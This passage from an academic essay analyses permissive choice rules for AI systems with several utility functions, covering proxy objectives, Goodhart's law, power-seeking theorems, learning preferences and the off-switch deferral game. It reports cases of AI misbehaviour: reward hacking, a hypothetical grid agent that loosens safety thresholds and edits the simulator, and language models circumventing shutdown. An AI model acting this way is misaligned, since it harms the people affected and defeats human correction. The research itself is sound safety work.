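Correlation between objectives has the same effect on options built from components as on random ones. In *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization*, Tanaka, Takadama and Sato (2026) generated 3,300 problems, each with 18 yes-or-no components whose contributions depended on one another, and checked all 262,144 combinations in each problem. The number of undominated combinations fell as correlation rose and grew with the number of objectives.

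The effect is also large for an agent that improves a plan one change at a time and stops when no single change gives a plan that dominates the current one. In similar problems with two objectives, *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (2012) reports an average of 82,093 such stopping points when the correlation between the objectives is −0.9 and 672 when it is 0.9.

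A new capability can therefore move the permitted set either way. If it makes the agent's best plans cheaper or faster, and every utility function values that, the improved plans dominate the old ones and the set may shrink. If it lets the agent give up a little of one objective for a little more of another, the set is likely to grow. (Whether the permitted options also become more extreme is a separate question, which the next section covers.)

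The permitted set also depends on how the agent searches for options. Tan, Tegmark and Chuang (2022), in *Pareto-optimal clustering with the primal deterministic information bottleneck*, looked for simple groupings of the letters of the alphabet that still help to predict the next letter. In a reduced version with 10 starting groups, they checked all 115,975 possible groupings and found 94 undominated ones, which form the Pareto frontier. The formula for independent scores predicts about 12. Groupings chosen at random were typically far from the frontier, and an established algorithm that maximises a weighted sum of the two objectives found only 9 of the 94. If an agent relied on such an algorithm, every option on its menu would be best under some weighting. Maximality and E-admissibility would then permit the same options, and the agent would never consider the other maximal ones.

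## Whether permissive rules allow extreme options as AI systems gain capability

The worry about giving an AI system one of these rules rests on four premises:

1. A more capable system can reach options further out on the frontier.
2. The rules permit any option that is best under at least one function in the value set.
3. Nothing in the rules ranks the permitted options or favours the status quo.
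4. The best option under one function can be disastrous under another.

If all four hold, a capable system may choose an option that is disastrous under a function its designers consider acceptable.

The second and third premises are true of all three rules. Maximality and E-admissibility also rule out the status quo when a new option is better under every function. Whether the first and fourth premises are true depends on the system, its menu and its value set.

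### Splitting a budget between two goals

Suppose a system has B units of a resource to divide between two goals. At first B is 10 and the status quo is an even split, (5, 5). As the system becomes more capable, B grows to 100. The system can leave units unspent, so (5, 5) is still an option.

Let u₁ be the number of units the first goal gets and u₂ the number the second gets. If the value set contains only these two functions and the budget is B = 100, E-admissibility, the less permissive rule, allows only the two extreme splits, (100, 0) and (0, 100). Maximality allows every split that spends the whole budget, including (50, 50).

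When the budget B is 10, every maximal split except the status quo is harmful, in that it gives one goal less than it has now. When B is 100, only splits that give a goal fewer than 5 units are harmful, and they make up 10 per cent of the range. Harmful splits therefore make up a smaller share of the maximal splits as the budget grows. But E-admissibility permits only two splits, and both are harmful however large the budget is.

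The size of the loss doesn't grow, because a goal can't lose more than the 5 units it has. The loss could grow only if the system gained new ways to take from a goal. For example, if the system could run up a debt of L units against either goal, the extreme splits would be (100 + L, −L) and (−L, 100 + L), and the loss would increase with L.

Adding the weighted averages wu₁ + (1−w)u₂ makes the compromises E-admissible, but only because all the full splits tie when w is exactly 0.5. It is best to give everything to the first goal if w is above 0.5, and to the second if w is below 0.5. Narrowing the value set can therefore leave an extreme option as the only one permitted. For example, if the designers decide that w lies between 0.55 and 0.65, both E-admissibility and maximality permit only (100, 0).

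Now suppose that each goal has diminishing returns, so that x units are worth √x. At weight w, the best split gives the first goal a share of

w² / (w² + (1−w)²).

If w ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, E-admissibility permits giving the first goal any share of B from about 31 to 69 per cent, whatever the size of B. Maximality permits the same splits, because any split outside this range is worse than the split at the nearer end of it under every function in the set. Interval dominance permits shares from about 14.5 to 85.5 per cent. Once B exceeds 16.25, every split that E-admissibility and maximality permit is better for both goals than the status quo.

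The table shows how the E-admissible splits depend on the returns and the weights.

| Value of x units | Range of w | First goal's share | Least either goal gets at B = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 100% | 0 |
| x to the power 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.7 to 98.3% | 1.7 |
| √x | 0.4 to 0.6 | 30.8 to 69.2% | 30.8 |
| √x | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.2 to 98.8% | 1.2 |
| √x | 0 to 1 | 0 to 100% | 0 |
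| log x | 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 to 60% | 40 |
| log x | 0.1 to 0.9 | 10 to 90% | 10 |

The shape of the utility functions and the width of the set matter as much as the choice of rule. But designers can't assume diminishing returns just to get moderate results. For example, if the two goals are saving lives in two regions and each life counts the same, linear functions are accurate.

### Objectives that leave something out

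Related research studies systems with a single objective that omits some of the attributes people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a robot that keeps increasing such an objective, called a proxy. Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. People value the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, the sum of all four rises at first, then falls as the system diverts resources from diversity and well-being.

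Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its proxy is at its minimum in that state. If one were not, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve its proxy.

The same reasoning applies to a value set if all its functions omit the same attribute. Lowering that attribute frees resources to raise all the others, which is better under every function. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore permit only options that leave the omitted attribute at its minimum. Suppose the budget in the square-root model could also go to a third goal that no function mentions. The system would still divide its 100 units moderately between the first two goals, and the third would get nothing. (Interval dominance might permit an option that spares the third goal, but only because it keeps some dominated options.)

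By Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, true utility eventually falls below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and pushing the world too far in any direction always makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Diminishing returns in every attribute are enough to meet the second condition, under some technical assumptions. Diminishing returns keep the split moderate when every function in the value set includes all the goals, but when the functions omit a goal, the gains elsewhere shrink while the losses from the omission grow.

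Later researchers asked when optimising an imperfect measure is harmful, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the answer depends on the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. If very large discrepancies are relatively common (a heavy tail), pushing the measure higher can become useless or harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same progression as the discrepancy's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's.

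*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops El-Mhamdi and Hoang's assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. When the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising as the measure rises, even though the correlation between them fades among the highest scores. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, the goal instead falls towards its minimum.

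We can apply the normal case to two functions in a value set by treating u₁ as the measure and u₂ as the goal. Suppose the scores under each function have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two scores have correlation ρ. An option that scores m under u₁ then has an expected score of ρm under u₂. The best of a thousand options under u₁ scores about 3.2 on average, and the best of a million about 4.9.

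| Correlation | Expected u₂ score of u₁'s best option, 1,000 options | The same, 1,000,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.9 | −2.9 | −4.4 |

In this model, a larger menu replaces the best option under one utility function with one that is worse under the other only if the two functions conflict, so the fourth premise is much more plausible for some value sets than for others.

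Evidence about capability is more direct for single objectives. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that when developers train a language model against a learned score for too long, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. It reports this pattern across training methods and model sizes.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which a highly capable agent causes a catastrophe. Their agent maximises a fixed proxy that scores outcomes, not the actions leading to them. In one example, an agent managing an energy grid's software tries to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then changes the simulator that would have revealed the danger. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to do much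 harm, because getting such changes accepted takes skill.

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on how much information the proxy must contain about the designer's preferences to be safe:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V, ε).

Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the outcome for which this chance is highest. V is the lowest acceptable performance, and ε is roughly how well an agent does if its objective is unrelated to the designer's preferences. D measures how far apart V and ε are, and grows as ε approaches 0. If V is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and p is one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs about 4 million bits.

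That is only half a megabyte, so the requirement isn't always prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues think it would be prohibitive for the coding agent, which might need millions or billions of terabytes. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They relax this assumption by grouping outcomes of equal value, and argue that the requirement may still be very large. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

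The theorem also covers an agent that follows E-admissibility by picking one function from its value set, without regard to its environment, and maximising it. The function it picks can't contain more information about the designer's preferences than the set did.

Under the same approach, Marklund and colleagues prove that even a proxy with very little information can improve on the starting point if the agent optimises it weakly enough. Developers do something similar when they stop training early or keep a model close to its earlier behaviour. Limiting the agent's capability in this way keeps the first premise from holding, but it also gives up some of the benefits of a more capable system.

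### Theorems about keeping options open

Some researchers expect capable systems to choose one kind of extreme option, gaining power and avoiding shutdown. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues prove that in certain environments, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Here "most" means most of the functions produced by taking a reward function and reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way.

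*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the game Pac-Man to explain the idea. Suppose the player can die at once, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Dying is best in two of the six possible orders, and staying alive to eat one of the fruits is best in the other four.

The two researchers extend the result to any rule that is *retargetable*, meaning that reassigning the utilities can redirect its choices from the smaller group of outcomes to the larger one. The extended result covers agents that choose at random among the best options, accept anything above a threshold (satisficers), draw at random from a top fraction of the options (quantilizers), or even minimise utility. If the larger group contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many utility assignments lead the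 rule to favour the larger group as lead it to favour the smaller.

Capability matters because an agent can't choose an outcome it doesn't know how to reach. Turner and Tadepalli note that an early learning algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no reward function could direct it to another room. They expect better algorithms to be more retargetable.

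Their theorem for choices based on expected utility assumes a single utility function, and neither paper states a result for rules that return a set of permitted options. But their more general theorem can cover such rules, because it applies to any input that permutations can rearrange. The input can therefore be a whole value set, with outcomes permuted the same way in every function. The three rules depend only on expected utilities, so if we relabel the outcomes in both the menu and the functions, the permitted options change only their labels. So if the larger group of options contains n copies of the smaller one, and the relabellings leave the menu as a whole unchanged, at least n times as many versions of the value set permit only options from the larger group as permit only options from the smaller.

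This conclusion is weak because a permissive rule often permits options from both groups. Suppose the value set for Pac-Man contains two opposed functions, and the three outcomes have the value vectors (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10) in some order.

| Rule | Orders that permit staying alive | Orders that permit dying |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising one function | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| E-admissibility, two functions | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
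| Maximality, two functions | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

More permissive rules more often permit the agent to die. If dying stands for accepting shutdown, permissive rules weaken the requirement to resist shutdown, but they still permit resistance.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) questions what these theorems predict, objecting that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. The objection is stronger for a value set that represents a particular person's preferences, because nobody chose that set at random from its rearrangements.

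Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep. The counting argument would then favour entering the network, although a sophisticated agent should treat it much like being switched off. He adds that a tendency to avoid shutdown is still far from a tendency to disempower humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but doubts that the claim is much use for prediction, because some options can't be ranked by how much power they give.

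### Choosing within the permitted set

One reply is to add a second criterion that avoids the extremes. With linear functions and all their averages, Levi's security criterion selects (50, 50) from the E-admissible splits. If the value set contains only u₁ and u₂, only the two extreme splits are E-admissible, and security can't separate them because both have a lowest score of 0. Applying security to the maximal splits would select (50, 50) in either case, but this requires the utility functions to share a common scale.

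The caution of a worst-case criterion also depends on what it covers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the worst thing their robot could do while still improving its proxy, which is to destroy a great deal for a tiny gain in that proxy. The best policy against this is to switch the robot off immediately.

The agent could also reject any permitted option that scores below the status quo under some function. Like maximality, this criterion doesn't require a common scale. At B = 100, it leaves the maximal splits that give each goal at least 5 units. It leaves nothing if E-admissibility has already reduced the choice to (100, 0) and (0, 100), so the agent would need to apply it before E-admissibility or have a fallback. It also protects the status quo even when this is hard to defend, since a slight loss for one goal can block an enormous gain for another. The counting theorem for the three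 rules doesn't apply to this criterion, which depends on the status quo as well as the utilities.

Neither criterion protects a goal that every utility function omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot holds all the omitted attributes at their current levels, and the proxy correctly values the rest, any improvement in the proxy is a real improvement. This is difficult because the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

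The agent could instead choose at random among the permitted options, so that it doesn't consistently favour one goal. If it picks uniformly from the maximal splits at B = 100, there is a 10 per cent chance that one goal gets fewer than 5 units. Over twenty independent decisions, the chance of this happening at least once is about 88 per cent. Under E-admissibility with only u₁ and u₂, a coin toss between the two permitted splits always leaves one goal with nothing.

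Random choice also restores the tendency to keep options open. In the Pac-Man example, maximality permits all three outcomes, and two of them involve staying alive. An agent that picks uniformly at random among the three therefore stays alive with probability two thirds, however the utilities are assigned.

### Letting people decide

The agent could also ask a person to choose among the permitted options. A person may notice a goal that the value set omits, while no rule for choosing with that set can reveal the omission. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a similar arrangement, in which someone checks on the robot at regular intervals and can replace its proxy. If each proxy covers the attributes that matter most at the time, and the robot never gives up more of the others than it needs to, people benefit at every step. But the robot must not change the world too much between checks, so one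 that works ten times as fast needs checks ten times as often.

They also combine this with holding the omitted attributes constant. Each new proxy then includes the attributes where extra resources would do the least and the most good, so the robot moves resources from the first to the second. Under their assumptions, the process converges on the best feasible state.

The person may be no better than the agent at ranking the options, however. Someone whose values are incomplete may not be able to choose between (30, 70) and (60, 40) except arbitrarily. (When an agent has reason to defer at all is a question for the next section.)

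Deferral also depends on the agent accepting the person's decision. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, cite experiments in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. They propose giving shutdown instructions lexical priority, so that no gain on the task can justify disobeying them. This gives up the usual continuity axiom, but the agent would then apply its choice rule only to options that don't defy a shutdown instruction. The option (100, 0) would remain, and an obedient agent could still choose it if nobody intervened in time.

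## Learning a set of utilities from people's choices

An AI system that acts for someone usually has to infer that person's value set from their choices. The representation theorems covered earlier recover a value set from a complete, error-free record of comparisons, but a real learner has a limited number of comparisons, and some of them are mistaken.

### Fitting several utility functions

Benavoli and colleagues let a person keep more than one option from a menu. They assume that a few hidden utility functions determine these choices, and they try to recover the functions from a list of menus and the options kept from each.

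For each function, the learner starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The usual choice favours smooth functions, so similar options probably have similar utilities. The learner also needs a *likelihood*, the probability of the recorded choices given particular utility functions. If the person never makes mistakes, the likelihood is 1 when the functions fit every choice and 0 otherwise. They fit a choice if they meet two conditions:

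- No option the person kept dominates another option they kept.
- For each rejected option and each utility function, at least one kept option scores at least as high as the rejected one.

To allow for mistakes, the model replaces these yes-or-no tests with probabilities that change gradually with the difference in utility. Mistakes are then most likely when options have similar utilities.

In one example, the options are numbers from 1 to 9 and the person has two utility functions. Offered 2.8 and 6.8, the person keeps only 6.8, because its utilities (9.47, 3.05) are both higher than those of 2.8 (7.25, 1.79). Offered 5.2 and 6.8, the person keeps both, because 5.2, with utilities (9.1, 8.88), is lower on the first function but higher on the second. From 100 choices among 60 options, the learner recovers both functions, up to changes that preserve each function's ranking.

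The learner's uncertainty about the person's two utility functions is different from the fact that the person has two. More data reduces the uncertainty, and the learner can reasonably average over it, but the person would still have two functions however much data the learner collected.

The researchers intend this likelihood to represent E-admissibility, but it is more lenient. In the running example, if U contains only u₁ and u₂, E-admissibility permits f and g. The likelihood also allows keeping f, g, c and h, which is what maximality permits. It even allows keeping f, g and d, although h dominates d. On menus of two, the likelihood and both rules agree.

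### Which rule, and how many functions

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) compares this likelihood with one based on maximality, which requires, for each rejected option, one kept option that dominates it. Suppose a person keeps two options with utilities (0.2, −1.5) and (−1.5, 0.2) and rejects a third with utilities (−1, −1). Neither kept option dominates the rejected one, so this choice is impossible under maximality if the person makes no mistakes. It is possible under E-admissibility because each utility function ranks one of the kept options first.

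Fitting the maximality model to choices simulated with E-admissibility gave the wrong relation between the two utility functions, while the E-admissibility model recovered it correctly. The E-admissibility model, which has the more lenient likelihood, is therefore safer when nobody knows which rule the person follows. If the person does follow maximality, though, it gets less information from each rejection.

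In *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023) start by fitting one utility function and add more until the model stops getting better at predicting each choice from the others. The table shows their scores for two datasets, where higher is better.

| Functions fitted | Simulated choices, two true utilities | 3D-printing data, three true utilities |
|---|---|---|
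| 1 | −882 | −16,335 |
| 2 | −34 | −186 |
| 3 | −42 | −152 |
| 4 | −50 | −160 |

A model with a single utility function does very badly because it can't explain why anyone would keep two options. Fitting too many functions does much less harm. In another simulation, accuracy rose until the model had the true number of functions and then stayed level.

These tests had a correct answer because the researchers generated the choices themselves. For 3D printing, they used measured roughness, strength and elongation as the three utilities. A real person's set of utilities may not have a definite number of functions. Under maximality, the learner only needs the corners of the set, because adding averages of them doesn't change the choices, but a set with a curved boundary has infinitely many corners.

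### Working from a list of rejections

If the utility functions are known and only their weights are uncertain, the learner can use a method that Decadt and colleagues developed for probabilities, which works equally well for weights. The learner keeps every weighting that fits a finite list of rejections and applies E-admissibility with all of those weightings.

A simplified version of their worked example has three utility functions and two menus.

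| Menu | Option | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| First | B | 2 | 5 | −9 |
| First | C | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Second | X | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Second | Y | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Second | Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The person rejects A from the first menu but doesn't say whether B or C is the reason. B is better than A only if u₃ has a weight below 0.3, and C is better than A only if u₂ has a weight below 0.2, so at least one of these conditions must hold. On the second menu, Z can be best only if u₂ has a weight of at least 1/4 and u₃ has a weight of at least 1/3. Those weights violate both conditions, so the learner rejects Z and keeps X and Y, although the person has never seen Z.

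The method does not allow for mistakes, so a single mistaken choice can leave no weighting that fits the data. The learner can check whether any weighting fits before using the data.

It also learns nothing from the options a person keeps. It doesn't distinguish between a person who finds all the remaining weightings acceptable and one who has a single exact weighting that the learner hasn't yet found. To learn that someone's values really are incomplete, a learner has to treat "I would accept either" as evidence.

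### What choices leave open

Choices among fixed options reveal only how each function ranks them. If we squared every score in the running example, maximality would permit the same options, and so would E-admissibility with just u₁ and u₂. But c's scores would drop from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.36, 0.36), and no weighted average of u₁ and u₂ would then rank it first. A learner that adds the averages to its fitted functions could therefore permit or reject c depending on whether it happened to fit the original scores or the squared ones. Interval dominance also needs the functions to share a common scale, which these choices don't reveal.

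Offering people lotteries with known chances would help in learning their utilities, because choices between lotteries depend on the gaps between utilities. It would also require assuming that a lottery's utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their chances. Benavoli and colleagues prefer to use the data to test whether a person's choices satisfy independence.

Someone may also keep two options because they can't tell them apart. In R. Duncan Luce's 1956 model, a person has one utility function but notices a difference only if it exceeds a threshold δ. A stronger version of the small improvement test can rule out this explanation. Suppose someone keeps both f and g, and we improve f twice, each time by enough for them to notice. In Luce's model, f started at most δ below g and has gained more than 2δ, so the person must now prefer f. If they still keep both, a single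 utility function with a threshold can't explain their choices.

### Forcing people to choose

Developers often train language models on comparisons in which a person sees two answers and must pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict these picks, and the developers then use it to adjust the language model. Benavoli and colleagues argue that this procedure is flawed from the start because it doesn't allow for answers that the person can't compare.

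They suppose that a person with two utility functions resolves each forced comparison by drawing a weight w for the first function. The weight averages t but varies from one occasion to the next. If x leads y by a under u₁ and by b under u₂, the person picks x with a probability of about

Φ( [ta + (1−t)b] / (τ|a − b|) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ is roughly the standard deviation of the weight. If t is 0.5 and τ is 0.1, the person picks f over c about 16 per cent of the time. They virtually never pick e over c, because c dominates e.

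Both f and c were acceptable, so the person made no mistakes. Yet a learner that assumes a single utility function would treat the 16 per cent as mistakes. The result depends on a particular account of how people resolve conflicts, but other accounts with some randomness have the same effect.

How much this matters depends on what the learner does next. A reward model that favours c captures something true about the person's average weighting, and c is an acceptable choice. But the model keeps no record that f was also acceptable, or that this was a case where the learner might have consulted the person.

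Forced answers can still reveal incompleteness if the same question is repeated many times. With the same t and τ, a slightly improved f, at (1.01, 0.01), is chosen over f every time but over g only about 52 per cent of the time. A model with one utility function and the same noise for every pair can't reproduce this, because f and g tie, so the improved f should be chosen over each of them equally often.

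To test how much the "both" answers matter, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga replaced each one with a coin flip between the two options and trained three standard preference models on the result. On the 3D-printing data, these models predicted about 74 per cent of answers correctly, while a model trained on the original choices reached 90 per cent. Some of this gap was unavoidable if the test answers also included coin flips. When "both" was instead replaced with whichever option was better on two of the three measures, the standard models reached 84 to 87 per cent on the same data. Across all five datasets, a standard model beat the one trained on the original choices only once, by 93 per cent to 91.

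### Are language models' own preferences complete?

Forced choice also limits what researchers can learn about language models' own preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked 23 models to compare pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated each question with the two outcomes in the opposite order.

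Larger models gave more confident and consistent answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled trios of outcomes formed a preference cycle. A single utility function also predicted larger models' answers more accurately. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current systems.

The researchers interpret the growing confidence as a sign of completeness, though they call it a proxy and say the preferences could still be random arrangements. The format can't show whether a model has gaps in its preferences, because it doesn't let the model say that it can't rank two options. A model might resolve a conflict the same way each time only because it was told to pick one. An even split between "A" and "B" could mean either that the options are equally good or that the model can't rank them. Allowing a third answer and then improving one option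 twice, as in the test above, would be more informative.

### When an assistant should defer

Benavoli and colleagues also ask when an assistant that has learned from someone's choices should let that person decide. They build on the off-switch game of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The assistant has found a new option x that could replace the status quo. It can carry out x at once, do nothing, or defer, in which case the person either allows x or switches the assistant off. The assistant aims only to maximize the person's utility.

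The table shows the paper's results, where "certain" means that the assistant has no doubt about the person's utilities.

| Person | Assistant | Deferring, with one utility function | Deferring, with several |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes no mistakes | certain | as good as the best alternative | never dominated |
| makes no mistakes | uncertain | always optimal | never dominated |
| makes mistakes | certain | never optimal | always dominated |
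| makes mistakes | uncertain | depends on the case | depends on the case |

Suppose that with one utility function, x has a 60 per cent chance of being better than the status quo by 1 and a 40 per cent chance of being worse by 1. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average and doing nothing is worth 0. A person who makes no mistakes allows x only when it is better, so deferring to them is worth 0.6. If the person makes a mistake with probability q, deferring is worth 0.6 − q, so the assistant should still defer when q is below 0.4. But an assistant that is certain that x is better expects 1 from acting and 1 − q from deferring, so it never defers.

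The researchers worry about forced comparisons because they make a person who chooses well look error-prone. An assistant that is certain of its estimate then has no reason to defer to that person. The problem arises only when the answers are forced and the assistant's certainty is misplaced. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, an assistant that used only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred, whereas assistants that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

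An assistant also has less reason to defer if asking carries a penalty. An assistant with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a person who makes no mistakes, and an uncertain one defers only if the expected benefit outweighs the penalty. The researchers conclude that people who want to keep supervising an assistant shouldn't penalise it for asking.

With several utility functions, they assume that the person allows x only if it dominates the status quo. Deferring to a person who makes no mistakes can then be dominated, although they claim it never is. Suppose x is equally likely to change the two utilities by (3, −1) or by (−1, 3), so acting at once is worth (1, 1) on average. The person can see which change would occur, but x doesn't dominate the status quo in either case, so the person always switches the assistant off. Deferring is therefore worth (0, 0), which is worse than acting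 at once on both utilities.

The proof wrongly assumes that the person can pick the better outcome under each function separately. The claim can also fail with the normal distributions the researchers use. If x's gains under the two functions are independent, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, acting is worth (1, 1) and deferring is worth only about (0.91, 0.91).

The problem remains if the person allows x unless the status quo dominates it. When the possible changes are (1, −3) and (−3, 1), the person allows x in both cases and loses 1 on average under each function, so doing nothing would have been better.

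The claim about people who make mistakes also needs a qualification. If the person can't rank x against the status quo, their mistakes produce a mixture of the two, which neither option dominates. Maximality therefore permits deferring to the person. E-admissibility with just the two functions rules this out, because neither function ranks the mixture first.

The failure of the first claim has the same structure as the earlier closed-box example, where an agent did worse by looking inside before deciding. The solution is also to adopt a plan for all the cases before seeing which one has occurred. The person can then allow x whether the change is (3, −1) or (−1, 3), and deferring is worth as much as acting at once.
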